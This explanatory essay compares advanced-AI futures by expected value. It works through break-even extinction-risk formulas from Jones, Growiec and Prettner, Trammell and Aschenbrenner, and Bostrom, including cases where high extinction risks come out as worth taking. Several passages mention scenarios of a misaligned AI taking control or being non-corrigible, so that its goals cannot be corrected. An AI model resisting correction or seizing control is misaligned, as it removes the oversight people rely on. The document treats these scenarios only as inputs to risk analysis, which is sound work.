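# Expected value, advanced AI futures, and the worth of human agency

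## What does it mean to compare AI futures by expected value?

Expected value is a way of scoring a choice whose result is uncertain. The chooser lists the possible outcomes, assigns a number to how good each would be, multiplies each number by the outcome's probability, and adds up the results. Economists and philosophers now apply this method to advanced AI, meaning AI that could do practically every economically valuable task better than people. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, sort forecasts for such AI into scenarios that range from explosive growth and abundance to human extinction after an AI with the wrong goals takes control.

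Three outcomes are enough to set up the problem. In the utopian outcome, worth u, advanced AI works as people hoped and brings great wealth, good health and perhaps very long lives. In the dystopian outcome, worth d, it causes an existential catastrophe, in which humanity dies out or permanently loses most of its prospects. On the present course, worth s, nobody builds advanced AI and life goes on roughly as it does now. The present course has dangers too. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, points out that about 170,000 people already die every day. Strictly, then, s is an average over the better and worse ways the present course could turn out.

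### The break-even risk

Let p be the probability that building advanced AI ends in catastrophe. Building it has an expected value of (1 − p)u + pd, and holding off has a value of s. The break-even risk, p*, is the probability at which these are equal:

(1 − p*)u + p*d = s

Rearranging gives u − s = p*(u − d), and so:

p* = (u − s)/(u − d)

The numerator is the value that success would add to the present course, and the denominator is the difference in value between the best and worst outcomes. If u > s > d, building has the higher expected value whenever the actual risk is below p*.

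If the present is worth s = 1, utopia is worth u = 10 and catastrophe is worth d = 0, the break-even risk p* is 9/10, or 90%. Anyone who accepts those values should go ahead even at an 80% chance of extinction. If utopia is only slightly better than the present, with u = 1.1 and d still 0, the break-even risk drops to 0.1/1.1, or about 9%. If u is 10 but the catastrophe is far worse than extinction, such as permanent mass suffering, with d = −90, the break-even risk is 9/100, or 9%.

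No forecast about AI changed between those three cases. Someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 20% should build in the 90% case and refuse in both of the 9% cases. Two people could therefore agree on every technical question about AI safety and still disagree about whether to build AI, because they differ on how good utopia would be or how bad the catastrophe would be. The two 9% cases also arrive at the same figure for different reasons, since success would bring little improvement in one, while in the other it would bring a great deal but failure would be horrific.

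Dividing p* by 1 − p* gives the break-even odds, (u − s)/(s − d), which is the possible gain divided by the possible loss. Only these gaps matter, so adding 100 to all three values or doubling them leaves p* unchanged. "Ten times as good as the present" therefore means nothing until we specify which outcome has a value of zero. In the 90% example, that outcome is the catastrophe, so the claim is that the gain from the present to utopia is nine times as large as the loss from the present to extinction, which is a much more contestable assumption than the original wording suggests.

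Several published models apply this formula with specific values. Bostrom counts remaining years of life, with about 40 for the average person without superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), 1,400 with it, and zero if the launch kills everyone. If x is the risk that it does, launching raises life expectancy when (1 − x) · 1400 > 40, which holds for any x below about 97%. Growiec and Prettner count the welfare people get from consumption over all future time, again with zero for immediate extinction. In one of their examples, changing only how fast extra consumption loses value (the curvature of utility) lowers the tolerable risk from about 45% to about 0.28%.

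Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race*, keep the probability of catastrophe fixed and vary how bad it would be. In their model, two rival states each decide whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. A safe win counts as 1, racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, and losing control counts as a loss of C. C can be larger than 1, because otherwise the model would treat an uncontrolled superintelligence as no worse than subordination to the rival. Both states race if C is low enough and pause if it is high enough. In between, the result depends on factors such as the size of the leader's advantage and whether the two trust each other. If we leave out the rival, an 85% chance of gaining 1 with a 15% chance of losing C is better than gaining nothing only when C is below about 5.7. The 15% is Roussel and colleagues' own reading of surveys of AI researchers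 and is debatable, but changing C can reverse the decision even if that figure stays the same.

*A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) leaves values out almost entirely. In the model, humanity either realises its potential or doesn't, and the best time to launch AGI is the time that makes success most likely. This avoids having to estimate how good utopia would be, but it also ignores how good futures differ from one another and, as Binder notes, leaves out futures of vast suffering. The d = −90 case shows how much may depend on setting d at zero, even though that can look like a neutral simplification.

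### Where the numbers come from

Twice as much money, or twice as many years, need not be twice as good. Daniel Bernoulli illustrated this in 1738 with a lottery ticket that gives an even chance of 20,000 ducats or nothing, an example retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*. The ticket pays 10,000 ducats on average. A rich man might sensibly buy it for 9,000, but a pauper would be unwise to. Utility is a number for how good an outcome is, and it allows for the possibility that extra wealth or extra years may add less and less value. The word causes some confusion because decision theorists use it to mean the strength of a person's preferences, while many moral philosophers use it to mean welfare, as Mogensen (2023) explains in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*.

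Ranking outcomes from best to worst is not enough to compare options by expected value. In another of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's examples, a walker faces a 60% chance of rain. Staying dry with free hands is worth 10, carrying an umbrella is worth 5, and getting wet is worth 0. Taking the umbrella has the higher expected value, 5 to 4. If the values are changed to 8, 4 and 2, the ranking stays the same, but leaving the umbrella at home now has the higher expected value, 4.4 to 4. By the break-even formula, the chance of rain below which it is better to leave the umbrella has risen from 50% to about 67%, and the 60% forecast lies between the two.

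The spacing between outcomes matters, and in 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern found a way to measure it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates it with holidays. Suppose a traveller likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. We offer her a choice between Bangkok for certain and a lottery between the other two cities, and adjust the odds until she doesn't mind which she gets. If that happens when Cardiff has a 3/4 chance, Bangkok sits three quarters of the way up her scale from Amsterdam to Cardiff. Her break-even risk is then one in four, the highest chance of Amsterdam she will accept in the lottery.

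Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that such a scale exists for anyone whose preferences over lotteries meet four conditions:

- Completeness: she can compare any two options.
- Transitivity: if she likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, she likes C at least as much as A.
- Continuity: for any bad, middling and good outcome, some lottery between the bad and the good is exactly as attractive to her as the middling one.
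- Independence: if she likes B at least as much as A, she still does after someone mixes the same chance of some third thing into both.

A person who meets all four conditions chooses as if she were maximising expected utility, and her utility scale is unique except for its zero point and unit.

Continuity is the most consequential condition here. It rules out the view that no benefit could justify even a tiny chance of extinction. Many people would say they wouldn't risk their own lives for ten dollars, yet, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, they would cross a street to pick up a ten-dollar bill, which carries a small risk of death. It is not clear whether this reply also applies to the death of everyone. Completeness is open to doubt too. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that some human values may share no common scale,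 and abundance and self-government could well be an example. Some critics of independence favour risk-weighted rules that give bad outcomes extra weight.

The theorem gives less help with AI than it seems to, even to someone who accepts all four conditions. It derives a person's utilities from the gambles she is willing to take, so she cannot use those utilities to find out whether to take the AI gamble, because her answer to that question was already used to derive them. Mogensen adds that the theorem does not justify treating utility as proportional to welfare, or to any other good, unless one has already assumed a neutral attitude to risk about that good. A modeller who wants guidance from the formula has to bring in a measure from outside, such as life-years or consumption, and defend it. As Carlsmith says in *On expected utility*, maximising expected utility makes a person's choices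 consistent, but she still has to decide for herself how much different outcomes are worth relative to one another.

### Consequentialism, and whose good counts

Saying that people ought to choose the option with the higher expected value is a moral claim, separate from working out which option that is. The moral theory that most directly supports this claim is consequentialism, which holds that an act is right or wrong only because of how good its outcomes are.

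Utilitarianism is the best-known form of consequentialism. Its classic defenders, Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick, held that pleasure is the only thing good in itself, that everyone's pleasure counts equally, and that the right act is the one that produces the greatest total of pleasure over pain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* divides this view into eleven claims, and a person can accept some without the others. Judging acts by expected value changes one of these claims, because the classic view judged acts by their actual results. Many consequentialists also reject the claim about pleasure. Pettit's *Direct Consequentialism Unlimited* describes consequentialism as a generalisation of utilitarianism that allows for goods other than happiness. Freedom, knowledge and friendship are common additions.

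Mogensen ranks futures from better to worse on the assumption that their goodness has some bearing on what people ought to do, but leaves open whether anything else does. Someone can therefore use expected value without being a consequentialist.

The numbers s and d can change a great deal depending on whose good they include. A person-affecting view, as Bostrom uses the term, counts only the interests of people who already exist, while an impersonal view also counts the lives of future people, including those whose existence depends on what is decided now. People now alive will die within some decades on the present course, so a catastrophe would take only those decades from each of them. On the impersonal view, the loss also includes every life that would have followed. The possible gain may also be larger on that view, if advanced AI would make those later lives much better or more numerous,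 so the impersonal view does not by itself settle the comparison. Bostrom adopts the person-affecting view and leaves the impersonal one for later work. In his preface to an online version, he warns that an all-things-considered answer would have to include other important factors.

### Two objections that are easy to confuse

People often complain that sums like these leave out what matters most. They may mean either of two things.

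One objection accepts the method but disputes the values put into it. If u measures only wealth or years of life, it omits agency, which is people's capacity to choose their aims and shape their lives and societies by their own actions. It may also omit meaningful activity, such as achievement, care or creation, which is worth doing for more than the pleasure it gives. Suppose a critic thinks that a rich world in which machines decide everything is worth 2 rather than 10. With s = 1 and d = 0, the break-even risk drops from 90% to 50%. If she thinks it is worth 0.9, the break-even risk is negative, which means that no risk is acceptable and even guaranteed success would be a mistake. But counting agency could also raise u if AI ended illness and poverty, which stop a great many people from shaping their lives.

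The other complaint is about rightness. Non-consequentialists hold that what people may do depends partly on something besides the goodness of outcomes, such as consent or rights. Many of them believe in constraints, which are rules against treating people in some way even when doing so would produce a better outcome. A critic of this kind can accept that u is 10, d is 0 and the real risk is only 5%, so that building has by far the higher expected value, and still say that a company may not expose everyone on Earth to that risk without their agreement. Revising the numbers can therefore answer only the complaint about value.

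That last claim needs some defence, because we could try counting the wrong itself as a loss. Let k be how bad it is to impose the risk on people who never agreed to it. This loss occurs whether or not disaster follows, so the break-even risk becomes (u − s − k)/(u − d), and a large enough k brings it down to zero.

A case from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* shows the trouble. Abe can stop Bert and Carl from breaking their promises, but only by breaking his own. Most people think he should keep it. Yet if broken promises are simply bad outcomes to be added up, two are worse than one, and Abe should break his. The same problem arises with k. If one company could prevent two reckless launches by making one itself, then, other things equal, doing so would give the better sum, but a constraint against reckless launches would forbid it.

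Some consequentialists reply that each person may rank outcomes differently, so that Abe gives special weight to his own promise. Schroeder (2017), in *Consequentializing and Its Consequences*, explains that an absolute ban on lying then becomes roughly an instruction to each person to treat her own lies as infinitely bad. This approach can reproduce the verdicts of a constraint, but the numbers no longer measure how good a future is from a standpoint everyone could share, as u, s and d were meant to. Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, argues that several kinds of moral theory cannot be recast this way, while Howard, in *Consequentialism and the Agent's Point of View*, argues that a consequentialist can respect constraints without giving up shared values at all.

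## How much risk of extinction could faster economic growth justify?

Economists who apply the break-even formula to AI usually start with consumption, the goods and services people use in a year, because they know how to measure it. Charles Jones, a growth economist at Stanford, asks in *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) how long a society should keep using an AI that makes everyone richer every year but might, in any of those years, kill everyone. A journal published the paper in 2024 as *The AI Dilemma* (Jones, 2024), and much of the later work uses its set-up.

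### When to switch the AI off

In Jones's first model, society chooses only how many years, T, to run the AI. While the AI runs, consumption per person grows at rate g, and each year brings a probability δ of extinction. If consumption starts at c₀, then after T years it is c = c₀e^(gT), and the probability that humanity has survived is e^(−δT). For simplicity, Jones assumes that all the growth and danger arrive at once. Survivors then consume c every year forever, and death has a utility of zero.

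Write u(c) for the utility of a year spent consuming c. Expected welfare is then proportional to

e^(−δT) · u(c₀e^(gT))

Population size and the rate at which society discounts the future multiply this whole expression, so they don't affect the best choice of T.

Running the AI for one more year has a benefit of g · c · u′(c), where u′(c) is the utility of one extra unit of consumption. The cost is δ · u(c), the chance of extinction times everything that extinction would take away. Society should carry on as long as the benefit is larger. Dividing both sides by c · u′(c) gives Jones's stopping rule:

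v(c*) = g/δ, where v(c) = u(c)/(c · u′(c))

The quantity v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years' worth of consumption. American policymakers typically value the life of a 40-year-old with 40 years left at about $10 million, or $250,000 per year of life. Average consumption is around $40,000 a year, so v(c) is about 6 today. It rises as people get richer, because an extra dollar matters less to them and each year of life offers them more. The society therefore stops once life is too valuable to risk for more growth.

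Jones works an example with g = 10% and δ = 1%. The growth rate is deliberately generous compared with the US average of about 2% over the past 150 years, and Jones calls the risk figures "completely made up". The ratio g/δ is 10, so the AI should run until v has risen from 6 to 10. How much richer people must be by then depends on the curvature γ.

With logarithmic utility (γ = 1), v rises by 1 whenever the natural logarithm of consumption rises by 1. Raising v from 6 to 10 therefore means multiplying consumption by e⁴, or about 55. That takes 40 years at 10% annual growth, and a 1% annual risk over 40 years gives a 33% chance of extinction. With γ = 2 and today's consumption set to 1, v(c) equals 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when c is 11/7, a rise of only 57%. The AI then runs for four and a half years, with a total extinction risk of 4%. With γ = 3, it runs for 2.4 years, with a total risk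 of 2%.

If δ is 2%, g/δ is 5, which is below today's value of 6. The society should then never start using the AI, whichever of the three utility curvatures it has. A society with log utility would thus accept a one-in-three chance of extinction from an AI with δ = 1%, but no risk from one with δ = 2%. With an even safer AI, at δ = 0.5%, the same society would run it for 140 years, become 1.2 million times richer and accept a 50% chance of extinction along the way. Few people would endorse that, which is a reason to distrust log utility at incomes so far above today's.

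### Why infinite wealth may be worth little

For any γ other than 1, Jones uses the utility function

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1 − γ)

When γ is above 1, the second term is negative and shrinks towards zero as consumption grows, so utility approaches the constant ū but never exceeds it. Jones needs the constant because without it every life would have negative utility and so rank below death. He sets it so that a year of life is worth six years' consumption today.

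With γ = 2, the utility function becomes 7 − 1/c. Utility is 6 at present consumption, 6.5 at twice that level, 6.9 at ten times and 7 at infinite consumption. In the break-even formula, the present is worth s = 6, infinite consumption is worth 7 and extinction is worth 0, which gives a break-even risk of 1/7, or about 14%. Log utility has no ceiling, so infinite consumption would justify any risk short of certain extinction.

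Even 14% is too high, because it comes from a model in which people who turn down the AI never get any richer. In Jones's second model, consumption grows by 2% a year without AI, and 1% of people die each year, which means a life expectancy of 100 years. With AI, growth is either 10% or infinite, and people face the risk of extinction once, at the start, instead of every year. Jones also tries a version in which AI halves the death rate. The break-even risks are as follows.

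| Curvature γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, deaths halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, deaths halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost log) | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

At γ = 2, going from 10% growth to infinite consumption raises the risk worth taking by only about two percentage points, while halving the death rate raises it by 24. Jones says this is because mortality and extinction are "in the same units", whereas consumption has to be converted into utility, which has an upper limit.

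The jump comes from how the model weights future welfare. That weight falls each year by 1% (the discount rate minus the birth rate) plus the death rate, for a total of 2% without AI and 1.5% if AI halves deaths. A steady stream of utility is worth 50 times its yearly amount (1/0.02) at the 2% rate and about 67 times at 1.5%. Welfare therefore rises by a third even if nobody gets richer, which justifies a 25% risk. Extra consumption adds the last few percentage points. But Jones holds the birth rate fixed, so fewer deaths also mean a larger population, and the model includes everyone's welfare. Some of the gain comes from additional people and would disappear if the calculation covered only people alive now.

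### A tolerable risk of 0.28%, or of 16%

Growiec and Prettner find far less room for risk. Their paper, which they revised in April 2026, begins with a tree of four uncertain events. Transformative AI may or may not arrive (probability p₁). If it does, it may take over society's main decisions (p₂). Its goals may then conflict with human flourishing (p₃). If they don't, it may still be non-corrigible, meaning that nobody can correct its goals when they later turn out to be wrong (p₄). The probability of doom is

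p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

Setting all four probabilities at 50% gives a 19% chance of doom and a 6% chance of abundance. In another of Growiec and Prettner's illustrations, AI is certain to arrive and 80% likely to take over, with a 10% chance of each kind of bad goal. The chance of doom is then 15%, much as before, but the chance of abundance is 65%. A forecast of doom alone is therefore little help in judging whether the gamble is a good one.

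In Growiec and Prettner's scenarios, AI takeover occurs on the path to abundance as well as on the path to doom. They argue that explosive growth requires handing decisions to machines, because slow human decisions would hold the economy back. AI that stays under human control makes growth faster but not explosive. Their welfare comparison does not count the handover itself as a loss.

Growiec and Prettner compare a world without takeover, where consumption grows by 1.75% a year, with a gamble that leads to either immediate extinction or much faster growth. With 30% growth and a 3% discount rate, the break-even risk of extinction is about 45% for γ = 1, 0.28% for γ = 1.5 and 0.001% for γ = 2. (The middle figure appears once in the paper as 0.0028%, but the calculated probability is 0.0028, or 0.28%.) They prefer γ = 1.5, in line with most empirical estimates, and conclude that a planner acting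 for humanity would refuse the gamble unless AI were almost completely safe.

Jones's figure for γ = 2 was 7%, thousands of times higher. Infinite consumption explains hardly any of the difference, since 10% growth gave almost as high a figure. Most of it comes from where the two models set utility to zero. Growiec and Prettner set it to zero when consumption equals 1, which they describe as a subsistence threshold, and keep it there when they change γ. Their 45% result requires today's consumption to be about 47,000 times that threshold. If consumption today is $40,000 a year, as in Jones's first paper, the threshold is less than a dollar a year.

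Because utility is set to zero at such a low level of consumption, a higher γ not only makes extra consumption lose value faster but also puts people today almost at the ceiling of utility. At γ = 2 the ceiling is 1 and present utility is about 0.99998, so AI can barely raise it. The next table shows the value of a year of life that each of their results implies. The last column keeps their growth and discount rates but moves the zero so that a year of life is worth six years' consumption, as Jones assumes.

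| Curvature γ | Published break-even risk | Implied value of a year of life, in years' consumption | Break-even risk if that value is 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 11 | 59% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 430 | 16% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 47,000 | 8% |

At $40,000 a year, 430 years' consumption is about $17 million and 47,000 years' consumption is almost $2 billion. Nobody's observed behaviour suggests that a year of life is worth either amount to them. After the correction, more curvature still means less tolerance for risk, as Growiec and Prettner found, but the claim that realistic curvature justifies an extinction risk of only a fraction of 1% no longer holds.

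Growiec and Prettner also ask about extinction that is certain but delayed. With γ = 1.5 and the same growth and discount rates, the planner would accept an AI that is sure to kill everyone, provided this happens at least 196 years from now. This is consistent with refusing an immediate risk of 0.3%. Discounting at 3% a year shrinks whatever happens after 196 years to 0.28% of the total, so losing all of it for certain is as bad as a 0.28% chance of losing everything now. Anyone who objects to accepting the delayed extinction is objecting to the discount rate, and so must also reject the immediate figure. If the danger instead keeps rising with the logarithm of consumption, the planner with γ = 1.5 never builds the AI.

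### Paying to make the gamble safer

Besides accepting or refusing the risk, the society could spend money to reduce it. Growiec and Prettner calculate that even with log utility, people should be willing to give up 87.5% of their consumption every year to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction. People would be very poor at first, but consumption in the scenario grows by 30% a year, so they would be back at their starting level in about seven years.

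Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans cut economic activity by nearly 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. Many experts think the danger from advanced AI over the next decade is at least that large. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). Spread over ten or twenty years, that is between 5% and 10% of income annually, which would be worth spending if it could remove the whole risk.

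Jones then allows for the likelihood that spending can't eliminate the risk. In his main case, there is a 1% risk of extinction ten years from now. Half of that risk can't be removed, and spending one year's GDP would eliminate half of the rest. Jones counts only people alive today. The best level of spending is then 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

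Those inputs are guesses, so Jones ran the model 10 million times with values drawn from wide ranges, including initial risks from 0% to 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65% of the runs and zero in 33%. Spending nothing is best when the risk is small or the money achieves little. In the main case, the first dollar spent brings roughly three dollars of benefit. If the initial risk were a tenth as large, or spending a tenth as effective, the first dollar would no longer be worth spending.

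The case for large budgets therefore depends largely on how much safety money can buy, for which Jones has only assumed ranges. The Covid comparison doesn't fill this gap. Jones grants that the pandemic was short and that there is little reason to think 4% was the right amount. People who stayed at home in 2020 were also mostly lowering their own risk and their family's, while someone who pays for AI safety research gets almost none of the benefit personally. Their sacrifices are some evidence of what safety is worth to them, but weaker evidence that they would agree to a tax. Jones notes the same problem with companies, whose choices impose huge risks on outsiders, and raises the possibility of taxing AI chips to pay for safety research.

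### Could faster growth shorten the danger?

In Jones's first two models, a society that turns down AI faces no risk of extinction. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) question this assumption in *Existential Risk and Growth*. If existing technology could destroy civilisation, a society remains at risk even if it develops nothing new. At a constant risk of 0.1% a year, the chance of lasting 1,000 years is about 37%, and it approaches zero over longer periods. Humanity has a long future only if the yearly risk eventually declines towards zero quickly enough.

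Suppose the yearly risk depends on the level of technology, rising at first as dangerous inventions appear and falling later as defences appear. A society that moves through the dangerous levels twice as fast spends half as long at each and faces half the total risk. The yearly risk rises more steeply at first, so acceleration looks reckless to the people living through it, even though it makes long-run survival more likely.

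Trammell and Aschenbrenner's second argument explains why the danger might fall at all. In their model, technology of level A would allow consumption of A, but society can choose to consume only a fraction x of that and give up the rest for safety. The yearly risk is

δ = δ̄ · A^α · x^β

where δ̄ is a constant and β is larger than α. Better technology makes the world more dangerous if x stays the same. Because β is larger, however, a society that holds its consumption steady and puts every further gain into safety can bring the risk down.

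A poor society consumes everything it can, and the risk grows with its technology. As it gets richer, extra consumption matters less and the future it stands to lose becomes more valuable, so it gives up more consumption to reduce the risk. The risk therefore rises and then falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this pattern an existential risk Kuznets curve, by analogy with a theory that pollution does the same as countries develop. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the change in priorities as a "pivot to safety".

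The pivot gives humanity a chance of surviving indefinitely only if γ is above 1. Otherwise, extra consumption stays so attractive that the risk never falls fast enough, and catastrophe is eventually certain. High curvature therefore makes Jones's gamble look bad, but it would also make a rich society careful, which complicates any simple argument that high curvature favors slowing down.

In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's numerical example, with γ = 1.5 and a present risk of 0.1% a year, the chance of long-run survival is about 65%. Jumping ten years ahead in technology raises that chance by 0.7 percentage points, because the society skips a decade with a total risk of about 1.1%. A project that added even 2% to the risk to achieve the jump would cancel this modest gain.

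The argument so far concerns the danger of living with a technology. If the danger lies in developing it, as in Jones's model, speed makes no difference. Forty steps with a 1% risk each carry a total risk of about 33% whether they take forty years or four, and the only way to lower the total is to take fewer steps. Speed increases the risk if several developments at once are more dangerous than the same developments one after another, perhaps because nobody has time to learn from the first before starting the second. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that acceleration has an ambiguous effect on this sort of risk. Launching a superintelligence whose goals nobody has been able to check looks much more like a dangerous step than a dangerous state, so the result that favours speed may not apply to the case that worries people most.

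The effect of faster growth on extinction risk also depends on which technologies accelerate. In the simplest version of the argument, they all speed up together, including both vaccines and engineered viruses. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which only the dangerous technology accelerates, while safety measures improve on a fixed timetable. In that case, a large enough acceleration reduces a positive chance of survival to zero. A boom in AI capabilities would resemble this example if safety research didn't keep up.

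Finally, the pivot to safety requires someone able to make it. In a 2019 online discussion of Aschenbrenner's first draft, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, one participant objected that countries build dangerous technology because they fear being conquered, and would still fear this however rich they became. The race between two states in Roussel and colleagues' model has the same structure. Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply in part that a policy failure would have to be severe and lasting to outweigh the benefits of growth, but military rivalry has often been both. In *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), a newer version of the paper, they maintain that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and may well be high. This is a good argument against permanent stagnation, but it gives much less support to rushing one particular technology, and it is compatible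 with a pause that lets safety work catch up.

### Can one person's curvature decide for a species?

Nearly every result above depends on γ, which economists estimate from individual behavior, such as how people spread their spending over time or respond to ordinary financial risks. Most estimates are above 1. Growiec and Prettner warn that using such a number for a decision about extinction is "uncharted territory".

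One of Growiec and Prettner's worries is that the standard utility function uses a single number to set both how reluctant people are to let their consumption vary from year to year and how reluctant they are to take risks. Someone could easily care a lot about one and little about the other. Economists have more general functions that separate the two, and Growiec and Prettner suggest using them in future work.

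Extrapolation is another difficulty. People's choices about savings and insurance show how they value moderate changes in their standard of living. The models extend the resulting curve to lives 55 times richer, or infinitely richer, where there is no behaviour to check it against, so the ceiling on utility at those levels comes from the formula. A ceiling seems plausible enough for more of the goods people buy now, but it is less obviously right for goods that don't yet exist. In Jones's treatment of mortality, the answer changes a lot when AI provides something other than more consumption.

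These worries affect how much the good outcome is worth. An individual's γ is still some guide to that, because when everyone gets richer, each person gains as an individual. But the models also treat extinction as a large number of individual deaths, plus the loss of whatever later lives the sum includes. Jones points out that this makes a 10% chance that everyone dies equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population, since each person has a 10% chance of dying either way. Many people think the risk to everyone is much worse, and counting it as worse would lower the break-even risk.

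Growiec and Prettner offer an evolutionary reason to separate the risk of individual death from the risk of extinction. A population that loses a random tenth of its members in every generation can replace them by having more children, but one that runs a 10% risk of extinction in every generation has only about a 0.5% chance of lasting fifty generations. Individuals may therefore accept risks to their own lives that would be disastrous for the whole species to take, and their everyday choices do not reveal how they feel about the risk of extinction.

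Growiec and Prettner account for any additional aversion to extinction by using a higher discount rate, which they vary anyway. This works if the aversion means expecting slightly more danger in every future year, but it fails for a single gamble at the start. In their own results for γ = 2 and 30% growth, raising the discount rate from 3% to 5% slightly increases the risk the planner will accept. With γ = 1.5, it also leads the planner to accept certain extinction after 118 years instead of 196. Greater aversion to extinction should make the planner less willing to accept it. A lower value for d in the break-even formula would represent that aversion properly, but no estimate of γ determines how much lower d should be.

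People also differ in how much risk they would accept, but the species gets only one gamble. Growiec and Prettner suspect that the political leaders and AI executives who will probably make the decision are unusually tolerant of risk. Income also affects how much risk a person should accept, even among people with identical attitudes. In Jones's first model with γ = 2, an average American should never switch on the more dangerous AI, which has a 2% yearly risk. But for someone who consumes half as much, the same formula values a year of life at only 2.5 years of her own consumption, below the stopping point of 5. She should want the AI to run until she is 71% richer, which takes more than five years and carries a total risk of about 10%. This assumes that the growth reaches her, which Jones's model guarantees by giving everyone the same consumption.

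## What if advanced AI could greatly lengthen the lives of people now alive?

In Jones's model, an AI that halved the death rate justified a much larger gamble than one that only made people rich. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher best known for urging the world to take human extinction seriously, considers a much larger benefit in a 2026 paper that surprised many readers. He argues that people alive today could rationally accept a high risk of extinction, because superintelligence might cure ageing.

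Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who must decide whether to have bypass surgery. The operation could kill her, but without it she has perhaps several months to live, and if it succeeds she gains many healthy years. Other writers have likened building superintelligence to Russian roulette, but someone who refuses to play roulette is safe, while people who refuse superintelligence will still die. Bostrom makes this point in reply to the title of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book on the subject, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, saying that everyone also dies if nobody builds it. Some 170,000 people die each day, or about 62 million a year.

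### How a 97% risk can be worth taking

Bostrom's simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. He judges each option by how many more years people now alive can expect to live. Life expectancy at birth is about 73 worldwide and the median age is a little over 30, so he assumes the average person would live another 40 years without superintelligence.

He assumes that if the launch succeeds, medicine will keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. Healthy people of about that age in rich countries have roughly a 0.07% chance of dying in any year, mostly from accidents and other external causes. Someone who faced that risk every year would live about another 1,400 years on average (1/0.0007).

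With x as the probability that the launch immediately kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

x < 1 − 40/1400 ≈ 97%

The general version allows for life after the launch being better as well as longer. Let m₀ be a person's yearly risk of death without superintelligence and m₁ the yearly risk after a successful launch. Let q₀ and q₁ be the quality of a year of life before and after. Someone with a constant yearly risk m lives another 1/m years on average, so never launching is worth q₀/m₀ and launching is worth (1 − x) · q₁/m₁. Launching is better when

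x < 1 − (q₀ · m₁)/(q₁ · m₀)

In the basic case, m₀ is 1/40, m₁ is 1/1400 and the two quality weights are equal. Bostrom also considers a case in which success adds only 20 years of life. The break-even risks are as follows.

| Quality of life after launch | 1,400 years left | 60 years left |
|---|---|---|
| Same as now | 97.1% | 33.3% |
| Twice as good | 98.6% | 66.7% |
| Ten times as good | 99.7% | 93.3% |

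The exact figure of 1,400 years matters little, since 400 years would still give a break-even risk of 90%. The result depends more on the assumption that a year of life in the distant future is worth as much as next year.

### How long should the patient wait?

A patient can also postpone surgery until the surgeons improve. In Bostrom's second model, safety research removes a fraction g of the remaining risk every year, while people go on dying at the usual rate. His formula for the best launch date amounts to launching as soon as the risk of catastrophe has fallen to

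(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r), where r = −ln(1 − g)

If safety research removes 10% of the risk each year, this threshold is 18.6%. A society that starts at 20% should wait eight months, and one that starts at 50% should wait 9.4 years. If research removes 50% a year, the threshold is only 3.4%, but the risk falls so quickly that getting there from 50% takes just 3.9 years. If research removes only 1% a year, the threshold is 69%, so a society facing a 50% risk should launch at once, because waiting would cost many lives and buy little safety. The longest waits occur when the initial risk is extreme and progress is slow but not zero. With a 99% risk that falls by 0.1% a year, the best delay is 58 years. (Bostrom's table has one misprint. For a 95% risk that falls by 1% a year it gives 14.3 years, but his formula gives 31.4.)

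Bostrom adds three adjustments. He discounts future years at 3% a year, assumes life after a successful launch is twice as good, and values each extra life-year less as a person gets more of them. The next table adds these adjustments one at a time. The delays are Bostrom's, and he assumes that research removes 10% of the risk each year. The break-even risks come from applying his formulas to a choice between launching now and never launching.

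| Assumptions | Break-even risk | Best delay from 20% risk | Best delay from 50% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life-years only | 97% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| Plus 3% discounting | 44% | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| Plus life twice as good | 72% | None | 6.7 years |
| Plus diminishing value of life-years | 61% | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

Discounting makes the biggest difference to the break-even risk. At 3% a year, a life expectancy of 1,400 years has a present value of about 33 years, and the 40 years people can already expect have a present value of about 18. The longer life is then worth less than twice as much as the current one, instead of 35 times as much.

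A higher discount rate also delays the best launch date if life afterwards is longer but no better. If life is also much better, a higher rate brings the launch forward, because an impatient person wants the better life to start soon. With a 50% initial risk, raising the discount rate from 1.5% to 5% lengthens the best delay from 10.4 years to 12.5 if quality of life stays the same, but shortens it from 7.7 years to 5.7 if life becomes twice as good.

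A better quality of life after launch always makes the best launch date earlier, but the effect has a limit. With 3% discounting and risk falling by 10% a year, immediate launch is never best when the risk is above 34%, even if life after launch would be infinitely good. Someone who expects a wonderful future has a strong reason to make sure she reaches it, so she should wait as long as safety is improving faster than her chance of living to see that future is shrinking.

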